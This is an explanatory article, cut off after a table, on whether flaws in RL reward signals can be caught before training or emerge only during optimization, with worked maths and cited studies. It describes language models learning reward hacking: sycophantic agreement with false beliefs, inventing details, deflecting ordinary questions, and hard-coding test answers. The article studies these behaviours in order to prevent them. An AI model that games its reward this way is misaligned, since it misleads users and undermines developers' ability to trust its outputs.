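# Checking reward signals before training versus catching exploits that emerge during it

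## How a reward signal trains a model and what can be checked beforehand

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to many prompts, a scoring system gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Developers use RL because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one without being able to write down the rule. But the reward only approximates what the developers want, and RL reinforces whatever raises it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists common signs of too much optimization in early chat models, including stock phrases, repeated hedging, over-apologizing and telling users what they want to hear.

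Developers can look for such flaws before RL starts by examining the scoring system and the human judgments behind it. They can also watch the model while it trains and test it afterwards. Checking early is attractive partly because training can take a lot of compute. Lambert reports that a single experimental run in research on scaling up RL can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. How much an early check can find is disputed.

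Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The base policy is that model before the RL stage. A reward signal is anything that produces the training score.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

OpenAI established the classic three-step recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by showing it good examples. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the model with RL against that reward model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL.

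A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a labeler has marked as better. Some interfaces also have labelers rate how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but for training its researchers kept only which response the labeler preferred. Chat products collect similar data from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side.

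The winning response may still be wrong, only less so than the other. Labelers also work under time pressure and follow instructions that leave room for interpretation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labelers do this, the reward model will learn to give confident responses higher scores.

Many developers now have a language model do some or all of the comparing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Bias is more worrying for someone checking the data, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of pairs and a consistent slant does not.

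The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To train it, developers need a formula that connects those numbers to the labelers' choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

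When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training fits these probabilities to the labelers' recorded choices by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gives to each choice. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response for a prompt doesn't change them. A reward of 3.2 therefore means little by itself, and anyone who wants to know what a reward model favors has to compare its scores for different responses.

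### Raising the reward while staying near the start

Once a reward model exists, RL uses it to train the policy in small steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them all. Training then makes responses that score above the average for their prompt more likely, and those that score below it less likely. For example, in a smaller group of four responses scoring 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.425, so the first and third become more likely and the other two less likely. Over 200 steps, the policy trains on about 100,000 of its own responses.

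That last detail matters for everything that follows. The training text in RL comes from the policy, and it changes as the policy changes.

Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from the sensible text it started with. Most RL against reward models therefore includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of training as maximizing

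average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base policy)

Here β is the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder training pushes toward high reward. (Many authors, Lambert among them, use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.) If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form. The probability of each response y to a prompt x would be

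new probability = base probability × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base policy flatters the user in 1 response out of 100, and the reward model gives every flattering response two points more than every other. With β = 1 the share of flattering responses rises to about 7%. With β = 3 it rises to about 80%.

If the base policy gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward. But language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice a large β can raise the probability of responses that would never appear in a sample from the base policy. The formula is also an ideal, which Shapira and colleagues note that common RL algorithms approximate when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

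Lambert reports that some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty because their runs were longer and their rewards seemed harder to game. Even without the penalty, the policy's drift is limited because it learns only from responses it already produces with some frequency, which tends to keep each update small.

Best-of-N sampling applies optimization pressure with much less compute than RL. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training. N controls the strength of the pressure, as β does in RL. If 1% of the base policy's responses have some feature that always earns the top score, that feature appears in about 15% of the winners at N = 16 and in about 63% at N = 100. Best-of-N imitates RL imperfectly because it can only pick among responses generated by the base policy, while RL usually moves the policy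 considerably further from its start.

### Rubrics and automatic tests

For some tasks, developers write a rubric instead of collecting preference pairs. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a second language model judges each response against it. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its looser principles cover precision and engaging language. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read it. But as Baldo and colleagues point out, it rewards only what its developers thought to write down.

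In mathematics and programming, a computer program can often score the model's output. It compares the final answer with the known one, or it runs the submitted code against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in these domains, but this holds only to the extent that the tests reject incorrect solutions. One of his examples checks a Fibonacci function on three inputs. A submission that hard-coded those three answers would earn full reward without computing Fibonacci numbers.

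RL does find loopholes in reward signals. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes to study when responses that exploit a loophole reach half of the policy's output.

### Reward hacking and the two distributions

An exploit is a way of scoring high on the reward signal without doing what its designers wanted, and reward hacking is the policy's use of exploits. *RH-Detect* (2026) defines reward hacking broadly, as any case of high measured reward without completion of the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a narrower formal definition, which applies only when optimizing the imperfect reward lowers the expected true reward.

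Nobody can measure true quality directly, so researchers use a stand-in. Baldo and colleagues treat a reward that keeps rising while the score on an outside benchmark falls as a sign of hacking. When they trained a model to reply as a clinical counselor, its benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising. In a parallel run on creative writing, almost all of the final model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

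*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) adopts the common explanation that reward models rely on spurious features, which correlated with quality in the training data without being part of it. Length is the standard example. If the better answers in the preference pairs were usually longer, a reward model can predict the labelers' choices fairly well by favoring length.

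Whether a check before training catches this depends on which responses it covers. The audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses used to measure the reward signal before RL. It can differ a great deal from the policy-induced distribution, which is what the policy writes once RL has optimized it.

Suppose a call center manager plans to pay a bonus for short calls. She first listens to last month's recordings and finds that most of the short calls were ones where the agent solved the problem quickly, so the bonus looks sound. Once it takes effect, some agents start hanging up on difficult customers. Her check was accurate for last month's calls (the audit distribution), but not for the calls agents made once they knew about the bonus. If a few of last month's calls had ended with an agent hanging up, she might have noticed beforehand that the bonus would pay for those too.

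### The checks in order of time

Between the first preference pair and the release of a model, developers have six main opportunities to look for trouble.

1. Reading the feedback data: people go through samples of the preference pairs or user ratings and ask what the winners have in common besides quality.
2. Scoring matched pairs: auditors take responses to the same prompt that differ in one behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and compute the reward gap, which is the average reward of the responses that show the behavior minus the average reward of those that do not.
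3. Best-of-N: auditors draw responses from the base policy, keep the highest-scoring one out of N, and see whether the behavior becomes more common as N grows.
4. A small trial run: developers carry out RL on a smaller scale and extrapolate, as Deng and colleagues do when they use ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast hacking in one with 4 billion.
5. Monitoring during RL: people or a second language model read the policy's responses as training goes on, especially when the reward and an outside measure part ways, as in a run that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes, where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.
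6. Testing the finished model: evaluators run the trained policy on benchmarks and realistic prompts that played no part in its training.

Reading the data, scoring matched pairs and best-of-N sampling are static audits, meaning checks that require no RL. A trial run uses RL, but it comes before the main run, so its findings can still change the plan.

### The two views

On one view, checking the feedback data and the reward model before RL shows which unwanted behaviors it will strengthen. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create" the biases in a reward. In their account, a behavior spreads when it is already overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward responses. The base policy and the reward model both exist before RL starts, so auditors can measure the reward gap then, and a formula links that gap to the change in behavior.

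The other view is that RL finds exploits far from anything a static audit samples, and that developers can catch them only during or after training. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the model's scores no longer reflect quality. Baldo and colleagues think it is hard, if not impossible, to avoid exploits when training on reward models alone, and they focus on finding exploits during the run.

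## The case for checking the signal first

A flagged behavior is an unwanted behavior someone has already named. If training only strengthens what the reward signal already favors, auditors can predict before RL starts whether such a behavior will spread. Shapira and colleagues make the most exact version of this argument. They work it out for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, but their main result applies to any behavior an auditor can recognize in a response.

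### How optimization reweights the base policy

The previous section gave the goal of training as average reward minus (1/β) times the KL divergence from the base policy, and stated the policy that best meets it. The derivation is short. For a single prompt, let b(y) be the probability of response y under the base policy and π(y) its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / b(y)) over the trained policy's responses, so the goal is the average of

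r(y) − (1/β) × ln(π(y) / b(y))

Because r(y) equals (1/β) × ln(e^(β × r(y))), the two terms combine into

−(1/β) × ln(π(y) / (b(y) × e^(β × r(y))))

The product b(y) × e^(β × r(y)) is almost a policy itself, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z, gives a proper policy π*, and the goal becomes

(1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the goal is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each base probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales. For any two responses, it multiplies the odds of one against the other by e^(β × difference in reward).

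Suppose a user states a false belief and 40% of the base policy's responses agree with it. The reward model gives each of those responses a reward of 1.2 and every other response 1.0. The odds of agreement start at 40 to 60, or about 0.67. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22, which raises the share of agreeing responses to about 45%. At β = 5, the multiplier is e^1, or about 2.72, and the share rises to about 64%.

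### From reweighting to a reward gap

Real reward models don't give every agreeing response the same score. To cover the general case, let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of responses that show it. Under the trained policy, that share equals the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Z is itself the base policy's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the original share gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

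change in share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's responses, is positive when responses that show the behavior tend to have larger weights e^(βr) than the rest. Under ideal training, the behavior becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. The right-hand side depends only on the base policy, the reward model and the planned value of β.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result simplifies. If p is the share of base responses that show the behavior, then

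change in share ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

In the example, the reward gap is 0.2 and p × (1 − p) is 0.24, so the formula predicts a rise of 4.8 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact answer of 4.9. The approximation also happens to be close at β = 5, but at β = 20 it gives a share of 136%, while the exact formula gives 97%. When scores vary within each group and β is large, a few extreme scores can make the share move in the opposite direction from the prediction.

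The factor p × (1 − p) matters as well as the gap. If only 1% of base responses had agreed with the user, the same gap would have raised the share to less than 3% at β = 5. An auditor who reports a reward gap should therefore also report the behavior's base rate, because the forecast depends on both.

The covariance rule also applies later in training. At any value of β, a small further increase in β changes the behavior's share in proportion to the covariance between the behavior and the reward under the policy at that point. An auditor can therefore repeat the measurement on a later version of the policy, but only the first measurement is available before RL.

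### Where the gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues show that when a reward model is fitted to human choices, its reward gap depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and average over all mixed pairs to get the mixed-pair statistic. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this statistic equals the reward gap.

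The gap of 0.2 in the example means that raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, a mild preference that a team reading a few dozen pairs could easily miss. At β = 5, this gap still raises agreement from 40% to 64%.

Counting wins is not a safe substitute for averaging log-odds. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the remaining tenth win only 1%. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, and so is the reward gap. An imperfect reward model adds further error, and the theory then guarantees a positive gap only if the raters' tilt outweighs the model's average error on mixed pairs. Both problems are reasons to score responses with the finished reward model as well as examine the data.

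The finding that raters favor agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the human choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The largest effects of any single feature were about six percentage points above an even split, close to the 55% in the example. Raters also preferred truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict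 when the user is wrong.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared responses that persuasively agreed with the user against responses that corrected the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The researchers had selected the sycophantic responses from thousands of samples to make them convincing, so these percentages come from a hard test and are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

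Newer data suggest that the raters' preference is weaker and patchier than the early work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly responses validated the user's claims in three preference datasets. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the winner was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

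| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Part of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, since people have good reason to prefer a response that confirms a correct claim. But a reward model could learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right, so an audit for sycophancy has to use prompts in which the user is wrong.

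The last column fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer the answer that reflects it. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and the column for all claims doesn't show the same pattern.

Raters could pass on biases other than a preference for agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful annotation may change what raters reward. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgments could shift in the same direction, and a quality check based on disagreement among raters would miss the change. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no evidence that such a shift has affected a deployed model.

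### A probe for the reward gap

The theory turns into a fairly simple recipe. Shapira and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They took factual questions with known answers and added a mistake by the user. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty. In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.
2. For each prompt they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first.
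3. They scored all 128 responses with a reward model and subtracted the prompt's average score.
4. They compared the average score of the agreeing responses with that of the correcting ones. A positive gap predicts that optimization will make agreement more common on that prompt.

They also compared the averages of e^(βr) for values of β from 1 to 100, which tests the condition for stronger pressure.

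Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored agreeing responses higher on average than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The models still scored corrections higher on most prompts. The share also counts every prompt where agreement scored higher equally, however small the gap, so a developer can't use it to predict how much sycophancy will increase overall.

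The instructions in the second step are useful because a base policy might agree with a particular mistake only once in a thousand responses. But they also lead the auditor to score responses the base policy might not have written without them. The two instructions may also produce different styles. A response written under the instruction to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and a reward model may score it higher for that reason. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or emotional tone. An auditor could reduce the effect of style by editing the responses in each pair so that they differ only in whether they accept the false claim.

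### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behavior by dividing the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative one. They ran best-of-N on another model, without instructing it to agree or to correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one.

Some connection was likely, because the same reward model produced the gap and selected the winning responses. But the result is less trivial than it may look, because the gap came from one model's instructed responses and correctly predicted the direction of change in another model's uninstructed responses.

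The test doesn't include RL itself. The researchers did compare one model before and after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, and found it more sycophantic afterward. But they measured a single checkpoint on the full set of prompts, so the comparison can't show whether sycophancy rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative.

There is some reason to worry about that omission. When Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N to optimize responses against Claude 2's reward model, the responses repeated users' mistakes less often, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's RL training, this behavior became more common. The best-of-N test started from a different model, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that best-of-N can reduce a behavior that RL training increases.

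Two later studies include full RL runs, and both mostly support the case for checking first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied rubrics used by a language-model judge. They screened 3,602 values found in real conversations with AI systems for ones that led the judge to favor sycophantic responses, and selected 20, including supportiveness and social harmony. For each selected value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model against a rubric that emphasized the value and another against a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

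After 1,000 steps, the model trained on the emphasized value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs. The average difference was 2.95 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%), having grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The screening therefore predicted the direction of the change, but the effect was small even for values chosen to produce it. Reading the rubrics alone would have caught some of the problems, since the one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

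Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against each of two reward models, running each combination three times. Before RL, following a user's wrong suggestion changed a response's reward by at most 0.18 standard deviations. After 600 steps, the policies were about as easily swayed by wrong suggestions as at the start, which the theory predicts when the reward gap is close to zero. This shows that a static audit can also give a correct all-clear.

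They also asked about things that don't exist, such as an invented law. The reward model built on Qwen scored made-up details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. Policies trained against it went from inventing details in 83% of cases to 97%, and from 95% to 100%, again in the predicted direction.

The Llama-based reward model is the exception. On the Llama policy's responses before RL, it scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, so an auditor would have expected more invention, but the share of responses with invented details fell from 95% to 30%. The policy had learned to deflect, and it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. The forecast may have failed because there was too little data. If 95% of 300 responses contained inventions, at most about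 15 were left for comparison. The instructed responses in Shapira and colleagues' recipe avoid this problem, but an auditor comparing invention with honesty would still have had no warning about deflection.

### What an early check costs and what it allows

Auditors can compare several reward models on the same responses, but a static audit still takes compute. A probe of 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each requires 128,000 responses, somewhat more than the policy generated in the 200-step run described in the previous section. The probe saves compute because it skips the training updates and doesn't have to grow with the RL run. In the project by Wang, Du and colleagues, the twelve main RL runs took 362 GPU hours, best-of-N scoring took 67, and all other scoring, judging and probes together took 59. Amounts of that size would be negligible next to the large experimental runs that Lambert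 describes.

Timing is probably the better argument for checking first. A developer who finds a gap in the reward signal before RL can collect new comparisons, rebalance the data, rewrite a rubric or choose another reward model. Once the policy has learned to exploit the gap, the developer has to find the cause and retrain, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025.

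Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the base policy's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average among its other responses. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.2 at every β, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 40%. Among policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this correction produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of uncorrected training. The correction doesn't remove any sycophancy that was there before RL.

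Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. The single penalty keeps average agreement at its original level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test either version in training.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar correction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize sycophancy inside an open reward model, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They tested this by having a language model comment on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one. As N rose to 32, best-of-N sampling made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less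 under the penalized one.

Any such penalty requires a detector for responses that endorse a false belief. Implicit endorsement is hard to detect, for example when a response leaves the mistake uncorrected and mentions only facts that fit it. The detector also becomes part of the reward signal. If it misses subtle agreement, training can shift the policy toward subtle agreement, and a developer who measures success with the same detector will see an improvement. Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, but their experiment used only best-of-N, so it couldn't show whether a policy trained with RL would learn to get around the probe.

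## The case that exploits appear only under optimization

A static audit covers only the responses collected for it, but RL can move the policy toward very different ones. If the reward signal is badly wrong about a kind of response that was rare or absent in the audit, the forecast can fail even if every number in the audit is correct.

Even under the previous section's formula for ideal training, the factor e^(β × reward) can turn a very small probability into a large one. This argument therefore doesn't require RL to create new biases.

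### A small group of responses can reverse the forecast

Suppose again that 40% of the base policy's responses agree with a user's false belief. Every correction scores 1.0. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0.8 and the remaining 1% score 5.0, perhaps because they contain an invented quotation. The average agreeing response scores about 0.84, so the reward gap is about −0.16. An auditor who looks only at the gap would expect agreement to fall.

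| β | Agreement predicted from the gap | Agreement after ideal training | Share of all responses that score 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 40% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 36% | 47% | 19% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 93% |

The forecast is right when optimization pressure is weak. At β = 2, however, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 5.0 by a factor proportional to e^10, or about 22,000, compared with e^2, or about 7, for a correction. The small group of responses that score 5.0 then makes up nearly all of the policy's output.

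Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the average gap. In their example, the rare high scores are among the corrections, so the average gap predicts more agreement, but strong optimization produces less.

A probe of 64 agreeing responses would miss the high-scoring group entirely 53% of the time. Getting that risk below 5% takes about 300 responses. Even a probe that catches one example can mislead, because with a single score of 5.0 among the 64, agreeing responses still average less than corrections. To see the danger, the auditor has to compare the averages of e^(βr) instead. At β = 1, that one example raises the average for agreeing responses to 4.5, compared with 2.7 for corrections.

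This version of the problem is probably manageable. If the same kind of response scores high across many prompts, an audit of 1,000 prompts with 64 agreeing responses each would contain about 640 examples, even if that kind makes up only 1% of responses. Such rarity is a reason to draw larger samples and use the right statistic, but it is weak evidence that static audits can't work.

### Exploits too rare to sample

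The argument is much stronger for rarer exploits. Suppose the base policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit scores 15 points higher than anything else. At β = 1, training multiplies its odds by e^15, or about 3.3 million, so it ends up in about 77% of responses. An audit of 128,000 base responses would have only a 12% chance of containing even one example. Best-of-N with N = 100 would draw it about once in 10,000 attempts.

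The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. When the policy concentrates on a response with base probability p, the penalty is about (1/β) × ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response at β = 1, that is 13.8 points, less than the 15 points of reward from the exploit. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 points to the penalty but makes the exploit a thousand times harder for an auditor to find.

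A good objection to this example is that a training run can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. A run that generates about 100,000 responses has roughly a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million response even once, if the probability of that response doesn't change during training. An isolated exploit is therefore about as hard for RL to find as it is for an auditor.

But RL can also reach a rare response in steps. Suppose an exploit combines three features: citing a source, attributing the claim to a government agency, and adding an invented statistic. Each feature appears independently in 1% of base responses. A citation adds 5 points by itself, the agency attribution adds 5 more only if there is a citation, and the statistic adds 5 more only if both are present. The full combination again appears in one in a million base responses and scores 15 points.

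Among 128,000 base responses, an auditor would find about 1,280 with a citation, 13 with a citation and an agency, and probably none that also contain an invented statistic. But RL can reach that combination in steps. The policy writes citations often enough for RL to reinforce them, and as citations become common, responses that also mention an agency become more common too. Once the policy regularly combines the two, about one in a hundred of those responses also contains an invented statistic, which RL can then reinforce.

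An auditor would have had some warning in this case, since the extra reward for citations is clear in 1,280 examples. But citations look harmless, and samples from the base policy don't show what rewarding them leads to. This seems to be the best version of the opposing view, because it explains how RL could find something that an equally large sample from the base policy would miss.

### Low test error and high regret

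*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the worry about rare responses in theorems about whether a reward model that is accurate on its test data guarantees a good policy.

The researchers measure test error as the average absolute difference between the learned reward and the true reward over some data distribution, divided by the true reward's range. Regret measures how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one in true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low test error but the policy that optimizes it has high regret. The researchers call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy below the regret limit.

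Their first result is that if every possible response has some probability in the data, a low enough error limit makes the data safe. For a single prompt, the reward model can prefer a bad response to the best one only if it overrates the bad response, underrates the best one, or both. Those two errors must add up to at least the difference in true reward, and each counts toward the average error in proportion to the response's probability in the data. So if no response has a probability below p, a reward model with an average error below p × L cannot prefer a response whose true reward is L or more below the best.

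Unfortunately, p can be extremely small. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error has to stay below one ten-millionth of the reward range. Real responses are far rarer. A response of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models write), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−60, so the average error would have to be too low for any test set to confirm. Fluri and colleagues prove a general bound that also covers tasks with many steps. It shrinks in the same way with the probability of the rarest case, and they show that nobody could loosen it by more than a factor of about 1.4.

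In practice a developer picks an achievable error limit, such as 1%, but meeting that limit doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose bad responses make up less than 1% of the data. A reward model could give them the top score, match the true reward on everything else, and still have an average error within the limit. A policy that fully optimizes this reward would write only these bad responses.

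Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many ordinary harmful answers, all with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could wrongly score that style highly with almost no effect on its test error. Collecting different data doesn't necessarily help. If there are more than 100 such styles, at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset, so no data distribution is safe at an error limit of 1%.

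Fluri and colleagues then add regularization, the general name for penalties such as the KL term. The encouraging result holds in a weaker form, in which a low enough test error guarantees that training improves on the base policy, unless that policy is already the best solution to the penalized goal. The negative result also holds, including in the standard set-up with pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and a KL penalty, even when the comparison data come from the base policy itself. It requires only that, for every prompt, the base policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

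Overrating the one-in-a-million exploit by 15 points adds only 0.000015 points to the reward model's average error on base responses, yet at β = 1 the exploit makes up most of the output. As a response becomes rarer, its weight in the average error falls in proportion, while the extra reward it needs to overcome the KL penalty grows only logarithmically. So for any fixed penalty, a rare enough response can be overrated by enough to overcome it without noticeably raising the average error. A developer can increase the penalty, but this also limits the improvements that training was supposed to produce.

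Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test of whether a data distribution is safe for training without a penalty. The test requires knowing the true reward, so for now it is useful only in small artificial problems.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a bias will usually correct the reward and audit it again. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that the correction can appear successful in the second audit and still make the policy worse. If a reward model favors both long answers and confident ones, removing the preference for length leaves the preference for confidence in place. Optimization may then increase confidence more than it did before the correction. The researchers call this reward bias substitution.

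They prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish substitution from a successful correction. The proof uses a simple hypothetical case in which three numbers describe each response. For illustration, these can be length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. Among the audit responses, the three numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

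The base policy's responses have the same variances but different correlations. Under ideal training, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −β times the correlation between length and confidence in the base policy. It changes average quality by −β times the correlation between length and quality. The proof uses four base policies, shown here for β = 1:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the correction |
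|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but another bias shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The definition of substitution counts a shift in either direction. With a length–confidence correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5.)

The reward model, the correction and the audit responses are identical in all four rows, so any score that depends only on them is identical too, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audit response. Adding audit responses or features doesn't help, because the rows differ only in the base policy.

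Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires an audit distribution that differs from the base policy. If the audit responses come from the base policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each response by e^(βr) and estimate how quality and every other feature will change, which is essentially the covariance method of the previous section. The theorem is therefore a much weaker objection to a probe built on the developer's own base policy than to public benchmarks with fixed responses. Lamparth and colleagues warn, however, that the weighted estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses the base policy rarely writes, so a developer who audits base samples still faces the problem of rare exploits.

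They describe a second blind spot that remains even with a fixed base policy. Many benchmarks only check whether a reward model ranks the better response higher. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the previous section's example, doubling the rewards would raise agreement at β = 5 from 64% to 83%. Correcting one bias often changes the scale of the rewards too, so an auditor should report the spread of scores before and after the correction.

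### A length penalty in a real training run

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in RL. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the average for its prompt. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

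| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence on TriviaQA | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 41% | 84% | 62% |

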